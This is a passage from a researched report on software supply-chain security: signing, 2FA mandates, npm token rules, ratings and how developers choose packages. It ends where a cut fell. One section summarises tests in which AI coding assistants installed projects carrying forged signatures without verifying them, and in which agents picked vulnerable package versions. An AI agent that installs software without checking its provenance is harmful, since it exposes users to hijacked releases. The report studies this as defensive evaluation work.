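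This is a fair answer about the level, because the specification explicitly bans that kind of interference. The claim that a Level 3 service would have prevented the attack is also plausible, but it covers only the route this attacker took. By SLSA's own account, the badly configured workflow that first let the attacker in is outside its scope. A Level 3 service also builds whatever is in the repository, so malicious code accepted there will receive genuine Level 3 provenance.

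HeroDevs was right that the signing had worked but wrong about the level. The mistake is easy to make because the provenance does not have to state a level, npm users rarely look up what their build service guarantees, and Level 3 is the highest build level. SLSA's guiding principles describe levels as a way to reduce security to "an easy-to-understand number", and a reader who sees only the number may take it to mean "safe". At most, a build level means that a particular service built the package from a particular source without outside interference. SLSA's own list of threats includes SpySheriff, a supposed anti-spyware program that was malicious but whose makers could have met Build Level 3.

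In its reply, SLSA suggests other defences, some of which would have been more useful here than a higher SLSA level. Both workflow runs that published the malicious packages ended in failure, so an alert for packages published by failed runs could have caught the attack within minutes. Independent rebuilding could also have shown that the packages didn't match their source. But on some registries, outsiders can match as few as a quarter of packages, so mismatches are too common to be much of a warning.

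Santos-Grueiro counted 119 malicious versions that came through a project's own trusted publisher. TanStack had 84 malicious versions, so at least 35 of the 119 came from other projects. Later in May, npm made staged publishing generally available, which holds a release in a queue until a maintainer approves it with a second login factor, according to The Hacker News' *npm Adds 2FA-Gated Publishing and Package Install Controls Against Supply Chain Attacks* (2026). If TanStack had required this, its malicious versions would probably have stayed in the queue, since the attacker controlled the release process but not a maintainer's second factor. Adopting staged publishing would not raise a project's build level, because SLSA's build track does not require a person to approve a release.

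## Software signing and two-factor login: encouragement against requirement

npm leaves each maintainer to decide whether to use staged publishing. Registries have faced the same choice, between offering a security practice and requiring it, with two older practices. The first is signing, in which maintainers attach a digital signature to their own packages. The second is two-factor login (2FA), in which a user gives a second proof of identity besides a password, such as a code from an app or a touch on a security key. Some registries require these practices and others only allow them, so the effect of a requirement is easier to see here than with badges or scores.

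### What a signature proves

A signer has two linked keys. The private key, which the signer keeps secret, produces a signature from the contents of a file, and anyone can check that signature with the matching public key. If the check succeeds, the holder of the private key signed the file and nobody has changed it since.

A valid signature is no evidence that a file is safe. The malicious releases of xz-utils had authentic signatures because the attacker had spent years becoming a maintainer and signed them personally (RedMonk, *Modern Software Registries are a Trust Service*, 2026). Signing protects against outsiders, such as someone who breaks into a registry and swaps a file.

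Signing works only if several steps all go right, and Schorlemmer and colleagues list eight ways it can fail. The signer may never create a signature, may use a wrong or corrupted key, may sign the wrong file, or may forget to publish the public key. Keys and some signatures expire, and owners revoke keys, for instance after a theft. The public key may also be published where the user doesn't know to look. Some registries, such as npm, avoid most of these failures by signing packages themselves, but users then cannot detect a change made inside the registry.

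### Four registries in 2023

Schorlemmer and colleagues measured signing on four registries where maintainers sign for themselves. They counted package files on Maven Central and PyPI, container images (programs bundled with everything they need to run) on Docker Hub, and individual changes to machine-learning models on Hugging Face. All the packages had at least five versions.

| Registry | Policy on signing | Items signed in 2023 | Signatures that were valid |
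|---|---|---|---|
| Maven Central | Required since 2005 | 97.1% | 72.9% |
| Docker Hub | Optional, with a dedicated tool | 1.0% | 100% |
| PyPI | Played down from 2018, removed in May 2023 | 0.2% | 48.4% |
| Hugging Face | None | 0.1% | 23.9% |

Multiplying the last two columns gives the share of items that a user could have verified, which is about 71% on Maven Central, 1% on Docker Hub, 0.1% on PyPI and less than 0.02% on Hugging Face. Maven Central's signatures are far from perfect, but its signing requirement still produced a verifiable share about 70 times that of Docker Hub, the best of the voluntary systems.

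Docker Hub's perfect score was almost guaranteed. Its signing tool checks each signature as it creates it, so maintainers cannot upload a bad one, and the researchers counted every signature they found as valid. The tool prevents mistakes by people who decide to sign, but it led very few maintainers to start signing.

The closest comparison is between Maven Central and PyPI, because maintainers on both used the same signing system, PGP. It is old and awkward, and researchers have been writing about its usability problems since 1999. Maven Central's maintainers still signed nearly everything because they could not publish there otherwise, which suggests that PGP's awkwardness was not the main obstacle to signing on PyPI.

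The statistics add less than they seem to. Schorlemmer and colleagues ran an analysis of variance, which tests whether the averages of several groups differ by more than chance would produce, on the registries' daily signing rates, and found overwhelming evidence of a difference. But the thousands of daily figures come from only four registries, and only one of those requires signing. That requirement was ten years old when the data begin, so the data can't be used to compare Maven Central before and after it, or to tell whether Java developers were more willing to sign anyway. The researchers describe their results as correlations that support a theory about incentives. Still, it is hard to think of anything besides the requirement that could explain a gap as large as the one between 97.1% and 0.2%.

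### Attacks and new standards had no visible effect

The charts show no simultaneous rise in signing on several registries soon after a security attack or official recommendation, as there should have been if such news changed behaviour. People who promote security standards often hope that it will. The researchers collected 12 such events between 2017 and 2021: six attacks, three US government publications or orders, and three industry standards, including SLSA's launch in June 2021.

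One of the attacks was a widely publicised breach of Docker Hub itself in April 2019. It forced over 100,000 users to secure their accounts, but signing there did not increase noticeably until early 2020. By then Docker Hub had redesigned its pages to show more information about each image, which the researchers think is a more likely cause of the increase. If they are right, making security information more visible had some effect, though the signing rate was still only 1% in 2023.

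The researchers tested individual events with t-tests, which compare the average daily signing rate before and after an event, over a window of six months. Each test gives a p-value, the probability of seeing a difference at least that large if the underlying rate had not changed. They required a p-value below 0.01, after adjusting for running several tests. For the SolarWinds attack of December 2020, in which hackers reached US agencies and companies through a software supplier, the p-values were 0.922 on PyPI and 0.021 on both Maven Central and Docker Hub. The last two would meet the looser limit of 0.05 that many studies use. The tests are therefore stronger evidence against a large effect than against a small one.

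Before-and-after comparisons of averages are also prone to false alarms, because they pick up any gradual drift in the rate, whatever caused it. After PyPI hid its signatures in 2018, the test showed a significant change on Docker Hub, which had no obvious reason to react.

The evidence on SLSA is weaker than the evidence on SolarWinds. Schorlemmer and colleagues ran t-tests only where their charts suggested a change, so they based their finding that SLSA had no effect on a chart alone. A maintainer could also have adopted SLSA, which covers build provenance, without using PGP. Maven Central's signing rate had little room to rise, and PyPI was discouraging signatures at the time. Still, after a dozen such events, the three registries without a signing requirement all had signatures on 1% of items or fewer.

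### Maintainers who start tend to continue

A package that has one signature is much more likely to have others.

| Registry | Chance that any item has a signature | Chance if an earlier item from the same package had one |
|---|---|---|
| Maven Central | 94.1% | 96.0% |
| Docker Hub | 2.5% | 88.3% |
| PyPI | 1.3% | 42.6% |
| Hugging Face | 0.1% | 15.1% |

Schorlemmer and colleagues conclude that the first signature is the hardest, because a maintainer has to learn the process and set up keys only once. That probably helps explain why packages tend to keep signing after their first signature, but a selection effect could produce the whole pattern. If 2% of packages always signed and the other 98% never did, the signing rate after a first signature would be 100%, even if starting took no effort. Researchers could separate the two explanations by helping randomly chosen maintainers through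 their first signature and checking whether they kept signing.

With Docker Hub's tool, 88% of later items were signed. Fewer than half were signed on PyPI, where signing took more manual work and the registry's operators showed little interest in it.

### Compliance without security on Maven Central

About a quarter of the signatures on Maven Central in 2023 were not valid (the study's table implies 27%, but its text gives 24%). The public key had expired for 15.0% of all signatures, the researchers could not find it for 7.3%, and it was bad for 4.2%. These maintainers had met the signing requirement, but a user who tried to verify their files would have got an error.

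The researchers counted a key as expired if it had run out by the time they checked, even if it was valid on the day of signing. Of the Maven Central files since 2015 whose keys had expired, maintainers had signed 16.8% after the expiry date. If that share held in 2023, only about 2.5 of the 15 percentage points for expired keys came from signatures that were faulty from the start, and the total share of faulty signatures falls from 27% to about 15% without the later expiries. The distinction matters less to users, who have no sure way of telling the two cases apart. They usually couldn't avoid the problem by upgrading either, because a newer version with an unexpired signature existed in only 26.7% of cases.

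This is a mild form of box-ticking, because maintainers must attach a signature to publish but get no reward for keeping the key current and easy to find. The share of valid signatures showed no trend between 2015 and 2023, which suggests that a requirement alone doesn't improve the parts of a practice it doesn't enforce.

However, required signatures were no worse than voluntary ones. Signing was voluntary on PyPI, and fewer than half of the signatures there were valid.

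### How PyPI gave up on PGP

In 2016, about 4% of uploads to PyPI had a signature, according to a participant in the forum discussion *GPG Signature support removed from PyPI*. GPG is a free program for making PGP signatures. Hardly anybody checked the signatures. Donald Stufft, a PyPI administrator, wrote that year that he knew of only one tool that verified them, a program that the Linux distribution Debian uses to find new releases. In a message quoted in *PyPI and GPG Signatures* (Warsaw, 2016), he said that Debian's packagers often responded to a failed check by switching it off or accepting the new key blindly.

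In March 2018 a redesigned PyPI stopped showing signatures on its web pages, although programs could still fetch them. In the mailing-list thread *GPG signatures invisible in new PyPI*, a Debian developer who relied on signatures asked how to tell whether an upload had one. Schorlemmer and colleagues found that the signing rate fell significantly after the redesign, but it had already been declining, so the redesign may have caused only part of the fall.

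PyPI removed support for PGP signatures on 23 May 2023. *Removing PGP from PyPI* (Stufft, 2023) reports an audit of the previous three years, in which maintainers had uploaded about 50,000 signatures made with 1,069 keys. Around 30% of the keys were missing from the major public servers, and nearly half of the rest could not be used for a meaningful check because they had expired or had no valid link to an identity. That left 36% of the keys usable. Even if those keys had made all the signatures, they would have covered only 0.3% of the files on PyPI from those years.

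One participant in the forum discussion objected that some of the lack of use came from "repeated signals" that PyPI might drop the feature at any time, not from a lack of interest. This is a fair explanation for the low number of signatures, because PyPI's administrators had talked about removing them for years, and a maintainer had little reason to learn a system that might soon disappear. It explains their poor quality less well, because the people who kept signing despite the discouragement were presumably the most committed, and nearly two-thirds of their keys still failed the audit.

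The largely automatic attestations that PyPI now accepts accompanied 17% of uploads in 2025, more than four times PGP's share in 2016.

### Two-factor login as a requirement

Attackers usually get into a maintainer's account with a stolen password. In one case PyPI reported, someone took over a poorly protected account, added themselves to four projects and removed the owner, though they didn't alter the packages. A second factor would normally stop an attacker who has only a password.

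Between 2022 and 2024 three large platforms moved from recommending 2FA to requiring it.

| Platform | Who had to use 2FA | When |
|---|---|---|
| npm | Maintainers of the 100 packages with the most dependents | 1 February 2022 |
| npm | Maintainers of the top 500 | 31 May 2022 |
| npm | Maintainers of packages with over 1 million weekly downloads or over 500 dependents | By December 2022 |
| PyPI | Maintainers of the top 1% of projects by downloads | Plan announced in July 2022 |
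| PyPI | New users who want to manage projects | August 2023 |
| PyPI | All users who manage projects or upload files | 1 January 2024 |
| GitHub | Selected groups of people who contribute code | In stages from March 2023 |

GitHub's *Securing millions of developers through 2FA* (2024) has the best figures on compliance. Nearly 95% of the contributors who were required to enable 2FA in 2023 did so. Adoption among all active contributors, including people the rule did not cover, rose by 54%. Support tickets about 2FA fell by a third, although GitHub had expected them to increase. It credits a simpler set-up process and a check 28 days later, which helped a quarter of users correct a mistake or replace a lost device before they were locked out.

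GitHub applied the requirement to developers based on how much damage their accounts could do, so the 95% figure comes from people with a good reason to keep their access. Developers with little at stake might have been more likely to give up. GitHub doesn't report how many of the remaining 5% left and how many had already stopped contributing.

PyPI was more worried about losing people. PyPI (2023) reports that reactions to its first requirement ranged from applause to "people deciding to distribute their code on places other than PyPI", but gives no number. Some people argued that supply-chain security mainly benefits companies and that volunteers should not have to do unpaid work for it, the same complaint that PHP's developers made about Scorecard. PyPI answered that individual developers are more exposed than companies because they have no staff to vet dependencies or clean up after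 an attack. *2FA Required for PyPI* (Fiedler, 2024) also describes a giveaway of 4,000 security keys, sponsored by Google, to lower the cost for maintainers of the most popular projects.

PyPI first planned to require two-factor login only for the top 1% of packages. It extended the rule because an attacker needs to compromise only one of a user's dependencies, however obscure. A rating or a partial requirement leaves carelessly maintained packages in place, and attackers will look for those.

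It is much less clear how many takeovers the requirements prevented. Neither GitHub's report nor PyPI's review of 2025 gives figures on takeovers. OpenSSF cites a Microsoft finding that 2FA prevents 99.9% of attempts to take over accounts on Microsoft's services, but most such attempts are probably bulk password-guessing, and an attacker who wants a particular popular package will try harder. Phishing can also defeat one-time codes from an app, because a fake login page can capture a code and use it at once. Security keys and passkeys resist this, and PyPI reports that more than 52% of its active users had one of these by the end of 2025.

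Other registries have been slower. *Two factor authentication across package registries* (2026) compared 25 of them in August 2026. Only PyPI and NuGet, the registry for Microsoft's .NET platform, required 2FA from every user. RubyGems required it for packages with over 180 million total downloads. Maven Central, where nearly every file is signed, had no second factor on its own login. PyPI has universal 2FA but no PGP signatures. Maintainers on each registry do what it requires, so a high rate of one practice is a poor predictor of the others.

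### npm's rules after the Shai-Hulud worm

npm's maintainers of popular packages had been under a 2FA requirement for three years when a worm called Shai-Hulud reached the registry in September 2025. It stole passwords and keys from infected computers and used them to publish copies of itself in other packages. SecurityWeek's *Application Security* counts 195 compromised packages and over 500 malicious versions. GitHub gives the larger figure as a number of packages, which is probably a slip.

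Automated systems cannot touch a security key, so npm let maintainers create tokens that publish without a second factor. Anyone who stole a token could publish too, however well the maintainer had protected the login. GitHub announced that npm would allow only three ways of publishing: by hand with a second factor, with tokens that last seven days, and through trusted publishing. It also planned to phase out codes from authenticator apps in favour of security keys and passkeys.

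npm has since tightened its rules in steps, but they are looser than originally planned. In November 2025 it stopped issuing classic tokens, its oldest type, and capped the lifetime of newer tokens with publishing rights at 90 days instead of the planned seven, according to GitHub's *npm security update* (2025). New tokens with these rights required 2FA unless the maintainer ticked a box to bypass it. On 9 December npm cancelled the remaining classic tokens and made 2FA the default for new packages, while existing packages kept their old settings, according to GitHub's *npm classic tokens revoked, session-based auth and CLI token management now available* (2025).

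In May 2026, after attackers published 639 malicious versions of 323 packages in about an hour, npm cancelled every token that could publish packages and skip 2FA, though maintainers could create new ones, VPN Central's *npm resets bypass-2FA tokens after Mini Shai-Hulud supply chain attack* reports. On 31 July, npm stopped such tokens from changing an account, for example by adding a maintainer or issuing more tokens. GitHub's *Restricting npm bypass-2FA granular access tokens* (2026) called this route "one of the largest credential-based attack surfaces on the registry".

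As of December 2026, an npm token that skips 2FA can still publish a package directly. npm plans to end this in January 2027, when such tokens will only be able to submit releases for staged publishing. GitHub's *Stage-only npm tokens for safer automation* (2026) describes an optional token that already works this way. Even that token can change which existing version npm treats as the latest, so a thief could still steer users towards an old version with a known flaw. npm has also tightened trusted publishing. Since October, a new set-up expires unless the maintainer uses it successfully within 48 hours (Smith, 2026, *npm Puts a 48-Hour Clock on Unused Trusted Publishing Configurations*).

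No public count shows whether these changes reduced the number of malicious releases, and the changes overlap too much for anyone to isolate the effect of one. Attackers have also adapted. The TanStack attack needed neither a stolen token nor a maintainer's password. Requiring a safer login blocks the attack routes it covers, which helps when attackers are using them, but npm took more than a year to deal with the exception it had made for automation.

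### The US government's self-attestation form

The registries can enforce their rules by refusing an upload, while the US government tried a requirement that relied on suppliers' own statements. After the SolarWinds attack, an executive order directed agencies to follow federal guidance on secure software. Under rules that the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued in 2022 and 2023, an agency could use certain software only if the software's producer had attested that it followed a set of secure development practices, according to CISA's *Secure Software Development Attestation Form*. CISA, the government's cybersecurity agency, published the final form on 11 March 2024. Suppliers of critical software had about three months to submit it, and others had about six.

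The form covered many of the same practices as the Best Practices badge and Scorecard. *CISA Self-Attestation Form Clarifies Secure Software Requirements*, a summary by the law firm McDermott Will & Emery, lists the main promises. Suppliers had to take reasonable steps to check third-party code, including open-source packages, record where their components came from, find and fix vulnerabilities, and protect the systems on which they built the software. The government called this an attestation, but suppliers certified themselves. Wording such as "reasonable steps" also left room for a company to sign without changing anything.

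OMB withdrew the requirement on 23 January 2026 in the memorandum *Adopting a Risk-based Approach to Software and Hardware Security*. OMB said the form had imposed "unproven and burdensome software accounting processes that prioritized compliance over genuine security investments" (quoted in Crowell & Moring's *Software De-Simplified*). It also complained that the form had kept agencies from setting requirements suited to their own risks and had not addressed insecure hardware.

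"Unproven" is fair, because no public study seems to have compared suppliers' security before and after they signed the form. For the same reason, nobody has shown that the form displaced real security work. Most suppliers had been required to submit it for only about 16 months when OMB dropped it, and OMB's new leadership was undoing a policy of the previous administration.

The memorandum remained on the White House list in July 2026. Agencies now decide for themselves what to ask of suppliers. They may still use the federal secure development framework that the old form was based on, but compliance is no longer mandatory across the government, according to Mayer Brown's *OMB Rescinds Biden-Era Software Security Memoranda* (2026). A company that sells to several agencies may therefore face several sets of demands.

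## What package users look at when they choose

Registries can refuse uploads and government agencies can refuse to buy, but a badge or score can influence developers through package users only if those users notice it and prefer packages that rate well. Developers asked by researchers how they choose packages rank ratings near the bottom of the list and security below ease of use.

### What developers say they look for

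Larios Vargas, Aniche and colleagues (2020), in *Selecting Third-Party Libraries*, interviewed 16 developers at 11 companies about packages they had recently chosen and identified 26 factors that had influenced their choices. They then asked 115 developers how much each factor influences them.

| Factor | Share who called it highly influential |
|---|---|
| Maturity and stability | 62% |
| Ease of use | 55% |
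| Documentation | 51% |
| Licence | 45% |
| Active maintenance | 44% |
| Security | 39% |
| Popularity | 30% |
| Frequency of releases | 3% |

Only 4% said that security had no influence, but some developers consider it late. One interviewee said that checking for vulnerabilities was important, "but I do not check it up-front". A developer who has already built a prototype around a package is probably less willing to drop it over a poor score.

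The survey may also overstate how much developers consider security, since people may be more likely to select it from a list than to bring it up themselves. In the interviews, at least 13 of the 16 developers mentioned popularity and only eight mentioned security. In the survey, which listed both as options, security ranked above popularity.

None of the 26 factors is a badge or a rating. Scorecard launched only that November, but project badges had been common for years. In *TrustSECO* (2021), a study of trust in software, interviewees wanted secure packages but mentioned no clear way to recognise one, which is the gap that ratings are meant to fill.

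Mujahid, Abdalkareem and Shihab (2022), in *What are the characteristics of highly-selected packages?*, surveyed 118 developers who use many npm packages and had them rate 17 factors, including badges, from 1 (not important) to 5 (very important). Documentation came first with an average of 4.64, followed by downloads, stars (the "likes" that GitHub users give a project) and freedom from vulnerabilities, which averaged 3.70. Badges came 16th with 2.25, which fits the finding by Trockman and colleagues that most occasional contributors say badges don't influence them.

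Security may have become more important to developers since then. Albrecht and Reitmann (2026), in *DCI*, asked ten developers to weigh the factors for a new package score, and they gave the most weight to security, code quality and project health. But ten people are too few to show a trend, and asking what makes a package trustworthy encourages people to mention security. The new score uses some Scorecard data itself, yet it correlated only moderately with Scorecard (about 0.4) across 92 popular Python packages, so a user who consulted both would often get conflicting advice.

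### What they end up using

Mujahid and colleagues also checked the answers against behaviour. Among npm packages with more than 100 dependents, they compared the most-used fifth with the least-used fifth, 2,527 packages in all. They then used a regression to rank the factors by how well each distinguished the two groups.

| Factor | Rank in the survey (of 17) | Rank in the regression (of 15) |
|---|---|---|
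| Documentation | 1 | 6 |
| Downloads | 2 | 1 |
| Stars | 3 | 2 |
| Vulnerabilities | 4 | 4 |
| Closed issues | 7 | 3 |
| Badges | 16 | 5 |

Vulnerabilities rank fourth in both columns, but in the regression, packages with a larger share of vulnerable versions were more likely to be among the most used. This is the opposite of what we would expect if users avoided vulnerable packages. As with Scorecard scores and reported vulnerabilities, the extra scrutiny that popular packages get could explain this.

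Developers say they disregard badges, yet heavily used packages have more of them. Badges may influence people without their realising it, but it is at least as likely that maintainers with many users put more work into the project page. Even the top result is partly circular, because a package that many others depend on gets downloaded whenever someone installs one of them.

Comparing existing packages cannot show whether the signal or the users came first. To find out, researchers have to change the signal without changing the package.

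### Two experiments with inflated numbers

In *Social Proof is in the Pudding*, Shen and Sood (2026) used GitHub stars and download counts to study whether an attacker could get developers to install a package by making it look popular.

For the star experiment, the researchers found 622 Python packages that had appeared on PyPI in the last week of April 2023 and had a public GitHub repository. They picked 100 at random and asked people they knew to star them. For a random 25 of the 100, they also bought 50 stars each from a commercial seller. The typical package had no stars to begin with. By 21 May, the 75 packages without bought stars were a median of 19 stars ahead of the untouched packages, and the 25 with bought stars were 69 ahead.

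Shen and Sood then tracked downloads from PyPI, excluding known bots. They compared medians because a few packages with very large download counts would skew an average. The groups did not differ significantly after one month, or at four more dates over the following four months. The extra stars did not lead to more forks (copies that other developers make to work on), pull requests, issues or releases either.

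The download experiment was much larger. From a random sample of 50,000 PyPI packages, Shen and Sood kept the 23,916 that people had downloaded at least five times and assigned 4,814 of them to the treatment. In early June 2023 a script downloaded each treated package 100 times, which raised their median count from about 20 to about 100. Afterwards, the treated packages gained about 0.2 fewer downloads a day than the others, though they should have gained more if developers chose packages because they were popular.

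Earlier experiments in other settings found that faked support attracts more support. Shen and Sood cite one in which small early endorsements on sites such as Kickstarter and Change.org increased later success, and another in which fake upvotes on a news site raised later ratings, though not for posts about IT. They argue that developers respond differently because they have to live with a bad package, and so look past the popularity figures to the documentation and the project's activity.

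The experiment could have missed a real effect of stars on downloads. It deliberately added only a few stars to each package because the owners had not agreed to take part, whereas commercial campaigns can add far more and keep adding them. The packages were also obscure, so few people probably saw the stars. Suppose that 20 people a month look at a new package and two install it. If stars increased installs by half, the package would gain one download a month, which is easy to miss with only 25 packages in the group that got the most stars.

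Shen and Sood argue that popularity should matter most for obscure packages, since users have little else to go on. This is reasonable for people who are already comparing packages, but it does not explain what would bring users to obscure packages.

The download experiment has a large sample but a weaker treatment. PyPI's package pages don't show download counts, so a developer would have to look them up elsewhere to notice the change. The experiment's statistical power is also hard to judge. It could reliably detect only an increase of at least about 83% in average downloads, so it could have missed a 50% increase. Shen and Sood say that comparing medians rules out much smaller effects, of 10% to 30%. But they calculate this from a median of 23,900 downloads, which is hard to reconcile with the median of about 20 they report elsewhere.

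The two experiments therefore suggest that a modest boost in popularity is unlikely to bring an obscure package many users, but they provide little evidence about large campaigns or well-known packages.

The evidence on stars applies only indirectly to security scores. A star shows that somebody with an account clicked a button, and developers who know that stars are for sale have good reason to discount them. A high Scorecard total takes at least some work, because Scorecard inspects a project's files and history. Users might respond to this better signal even if they ignore stars. But the npm developers ranked stars third and badges 16th. If stars have no visible effect on developers who say they value them, a badge showing a security score may have even less.

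A more direct test would be easy to run. Shen and Sood suggest showing developers invented package profiles that vary randomly in stars, downloads, documentation and other features, then asking which they would pick. Adding a security score to the profiles would show how much weight developers give it, although people may be more careful in a survey than when choosing packages at work.

### The market for fake stars

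There is a market in GitHub stars because enough people believe that stars attract users, whether or not they do. In *Six Million (Suspected) Fake Stars on GitHub*, He, Kapravelos and colleagues (2024) searched five and a half years of GitHub activity, up to December 2024, for two patterns that suggest fake stars. One is an account that stars a single repository, does almost nothing else and then becomes inactive. The other is a group of at least 50 accounts that star the same ten or more repositories within the same short periods, as they would if a seller were filling a list of orders.

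The search found six million suspected fake stars. To avoid accusing projects that had only attracted some odd accounts, the researchers kept only repositories with a sudden spike, in which fake stars made up more than half of a month's total. That left 18,617 repositories. In July 2024, the worst month, about one in six of the repositories that gained 50 or more stars appeared to have run a fake-star campaign.

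Two checks support the method, though it can't prove that any particular star is fake. It found 81% of the repositories in a malware campaign that other researchers had already exposed. Of the repositories it flagged, 90% had since disappeared from GitHub, compared with 5% of a random sample.

Most of the vanished repositories had names that suggested pirated software, game cheats or cryptocurrency bots, and He and colleagues infer that most of these were malware. Many of the remaining repositories promoted genuine projects, often in AI or blockchain, where investors sometimes treat stars as a sign of success.

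Few of these campaigns were aimed at package users. Only 229 of the repositories had published a package in a registry, and 70% of their 738 packages had no other package depending on them. Fake stars also don't seem to attract much real interest. In the researchers' model, doubling a month's fake stars goes with about 5% more real stars the following month, while doubling its real stars goes with about 29% more. From the third month on, the association with fake stars turns slightly negative. These are correlations, and a maintainer who buys stars may be bad at attracting users for other reasons.

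So the trade is good evidence that people will fake a signal others rely on, but weak evidence that faking it works. If package users came to rely on security scores, sellers would probably try to fake those too. Some points would be easy to fake; for example, a rented account could approve changes to satisfy Scorecard's code-review check.

### Rules that choose for the developer

Some companies do not leave the choice to individual developers. Larios Vargas and colleagues interviewed a developer at a bank who said that a security team inspects new packages before anyone may use them. The bank encouraged teams to pick from a catalogue of approved software, and a team that wanted something else had to argue for it. Among the survey respondents, though, only 4% said that other teams had a high influence on their choices, and 8% said the same of company culture and policies. Shen and Sood write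 that companies increasingly use scanning tools and internal registries to control what developers can install.

A company rule could make ratings matter much more, because only the person who sets the rule has to see, understand and believe the rating. The rule then applies to every choice, including those of developers who have never heard of Scorecard.

It is hard for a company to choose a minimum Scorecard score for the packages it allows. In Zahan's npm data, a minimum of 3 would block about three-quarters of packages, and OpenSSF's threshold of 7 would block nearly all of them. Popular packages score somewhat higher, but a typical JavaScript project with 160 dependencies would still need a long list of exceptions. Exceptions weaken a rule, as happened when developers exempted whole packages from pnpm's provenance check. A company could avoid much of this by using Scorecard's structured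 results to block packages based on single facts instead of the total score.

A milder option is to show developers the rating when they choose a package and leave the decision to them. GitHub's dependency-review tool can display the Scorecard result for each package that a pull request adds, and by default it puts a warning beside any score below 3. Developers can easily start to ignore a warning that appears beside most of the smaller packages.

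Rarer warnings may get more attention. He et al. worked with Socket, a security company, to alert its customers when a package they use has a history of fake stars. The alert was rare, appearing for 283 of two million software inventories, or about one in 7,000. The researchers do not report whether any customer dropped a package because of it.

### Packages chosen by AI coding agents

Coding agents, AI systems that carry out programming tasks on their own, now choose many packages without a person comparing the options. In tests for *A Study of LLMs' Preferences for Libraries and Programming Languages* (2025), each language model used only 32 to 39 different Python packages across hundreds of varied tasks. *The Impact of Configuring Agentic AI Coding Tools on Build-vs-Buy Decisions* (2026), a plan for an experiment, cites evidence that such preferences change when a coding tool switches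 to a new version of its model. This suggests the preferences come from the model's training rather than a fresh comparison of packages. If so, a rating published after training cannot affect the choice unless something shows it to the agent.

Agents also do somewhat worse than people at avoiding versions with known flaws. Singla, Çakar and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Benchmark for Dependency Decision-Making*, examined 117,062 dependency changes in popular GitHub projects. When agents added or updated a package, they picked a version with an already published vulnerability 2.46% of the time, compared with 1.64% for people. A safe version was available in 87% of the agents' cases. Overall, the agents introduced 98 more vulnerabilities than they fixed, while people fixed 1,316 more than they introduced.

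The comparison of fixes is probably unfair to the agents. Singla and colleagues warn that the two groups may have been doing different tasks, and their totals suggest they were. Pull requests by people changed almost ten dependencies each on average, while those by agents changed fewer than two. Many of the human pull requests were probably bulk updates, which remove dozens of old vulnerabilities at once. The data also don't cover the newest agents.

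Shan (2026), in *Do AI Coding Assistants Check Before They Install?*, tested whether AI assistants read security signals. Shan made nine versions of each of six open-source research projects. One version was unchanged, and others had a signed release, a provenance attestation, a list of components or a statement of the project's official channels. Some had a signature or attestation from the wrong issuer, as a hijacked release would. Shan asked three models to install the projects in 1,920 trials and judged them by logs of their actions rather than their own accounts.

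In nine trials, or 0.5%, the assistants opened one of these signals before installing. They never ran a command to verify one, so forged signatures went unnoticed. Requiring them to ask for approval before each command made no difference. In a smaller set of trials with stronger models, the most capable one cost about a dollar per trial and also verified nothing.

The assistants Shan tested had to install a project that someone else had picked, so the experiment does not show how they would choose between a package with good signals and one without. It also covers signatures and provenance, not Scorecard results. But an assistant that ignores a forged signature on software it is installing seems unlikely to look up the software's score unprompted.

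Shan concludes that the check has to be part of the program that sends the model tasks and carries out its commands. This is the same remedy as a company rule, and it may be easier to apply to agents because every installation passes through that program.

OpenSSF recommends telling agents to "prefer the latest stable release", but an agent may not do so. *YUL* (2026) describes a tool that looks up each package in the registry when an agent tries to add it, and blocks any version but the latest. However, an agent that always took the newest version would be among the first to install a malicious release, so a rule for agents probably also needs a waiting period. This would have kept out most of the malicious releases that Santos-Grueiro examined.

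## Public rankings of spam senders and restaurant hygiene

Shen and Sood assigned fake popularity at random, but nobody seems to have run such an experiment with a security rating for open-source packages. Researchers have run one with organisations that send spam, and health officials in the Seattle area ran one with restaurant hygiene ratings. A famous success story about restaurant grades in Los Angeles went unexamined for about 15 years and did not hold up when it was examined.

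### Ranking organisations by their spam

Most spam comes from ordinary computers that attackers have infected with programs called bots. Brooks puts the share at 90% in *Spam Shaming to Improve Cybersecurity*. An organisation that sends a lot of spam therefore probably has machines it doesn't fully control, and outsiders can count the spam without its cooperation. The organisation has little reason to act, because the spam lands in other people's inboxes. Open-source maintainers are in a similar position, since a careless release mostly harms their users.

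Tang, Linden and colleagues ran the first test in *Improving Internet Security Through Social Information and Social Comparison* (2013). They built a website, SpamRankings.net, that named the organisations with the worst spam records in some countries but not others. They then compared 1,718 networks across eight countries, each run by a single operator such as an internet provider. Networks in the countries the site covered sent about 16% less spam than the others.

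This evidence is weaker than the sample of 1,718 networks suggests, because the ranking applied to whole countries. If the police had shut down a large group of bots in one ranked country, spam would have dropped across many of its networks at once, and the study would have attributed the drop to the ranking. The ranking also had the unwelcome side effect that networks cut their own spam less when they saw more coming from the worst offender, which may be because seeing one terrible organisation at the top reassures everybody below it.

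He, Lee and colleagues (2016), in *How Would Information Disclosure Influence Organizations’ Outbound Spam Volume?*, assigned the treatment at random instead. They put 7,919 organisations in the United States into groups of three, matched by industry and size. In each group, one organisation heard nothing, another got an email with its spam volume, some of the internet addresses the spam came from, and its rank among its peers, and the third got a similar report and learned that anyone could look up its figures on a public website. The researchers then counted spam from all the organisations for six months.

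The private report had no effect. The public one had no effect on most organisations either, but the heaviest quarter of spammers cut their spam by about a third. Andrew Whinston, who worked on both studies, told Brooks that the smaller spammers probably sent too little to worry about. Technology firms and service organisations such as banks, hospitals and universities responded most strongly.

Organisations' tendency to send less spam after a bad month can't explain the result, because the heavy spammers in the untreated group would have improved for the same reason. The result still deserves more caution than one that held across the whole sample, because it appears only among the heavy spammers, roughly 660 of the 2,640 or so organisations in each group.

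The difference between the two emails is the result most relevant to security scorecards. Both told the organisation what was wrong and where, but only the one that raised the prospect of other people seeing the problem led to action, much as in the Wisconsin hospital experiment. Brooks doesn't report whether customers looked at the website. The organisations may have acted to protect their reputation before anyone looked.

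Unlike the private email, Scorecard publishes its results, but it does not send them to maintainers, many of whom have never heard of it. The spam experiment suggests that publishing and emailing results work in combination, although it had no group whose results were published without an email. It therefore cannot show how much the email added.

Spam volume is a better thing to rank than most of what Scorecard checks, because it measures harm to other people rather than a practice meant to prevent it. A company can still game the ranking by blocking outgoing mail from its infected machines, which lowers the count but leaves the bots in place to steal data.

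*Information Disclosure and Security Policy Design*, by Choi, Zhuang and colleagues, describes a later experiment on 1,262 firms in Asia, 631 of which received information about their security. The experiment measured outgoing spam and the hosting of phishing websites, which imitate real ones to steal passwords. Spam from the informed firms fell significantly, but the effect on phishing sites was only marginal. Firms may have fixed the easier problem, or phishing sites may be too rare for a sample of that size to show a change.

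### The Los Angeles hygiene grades

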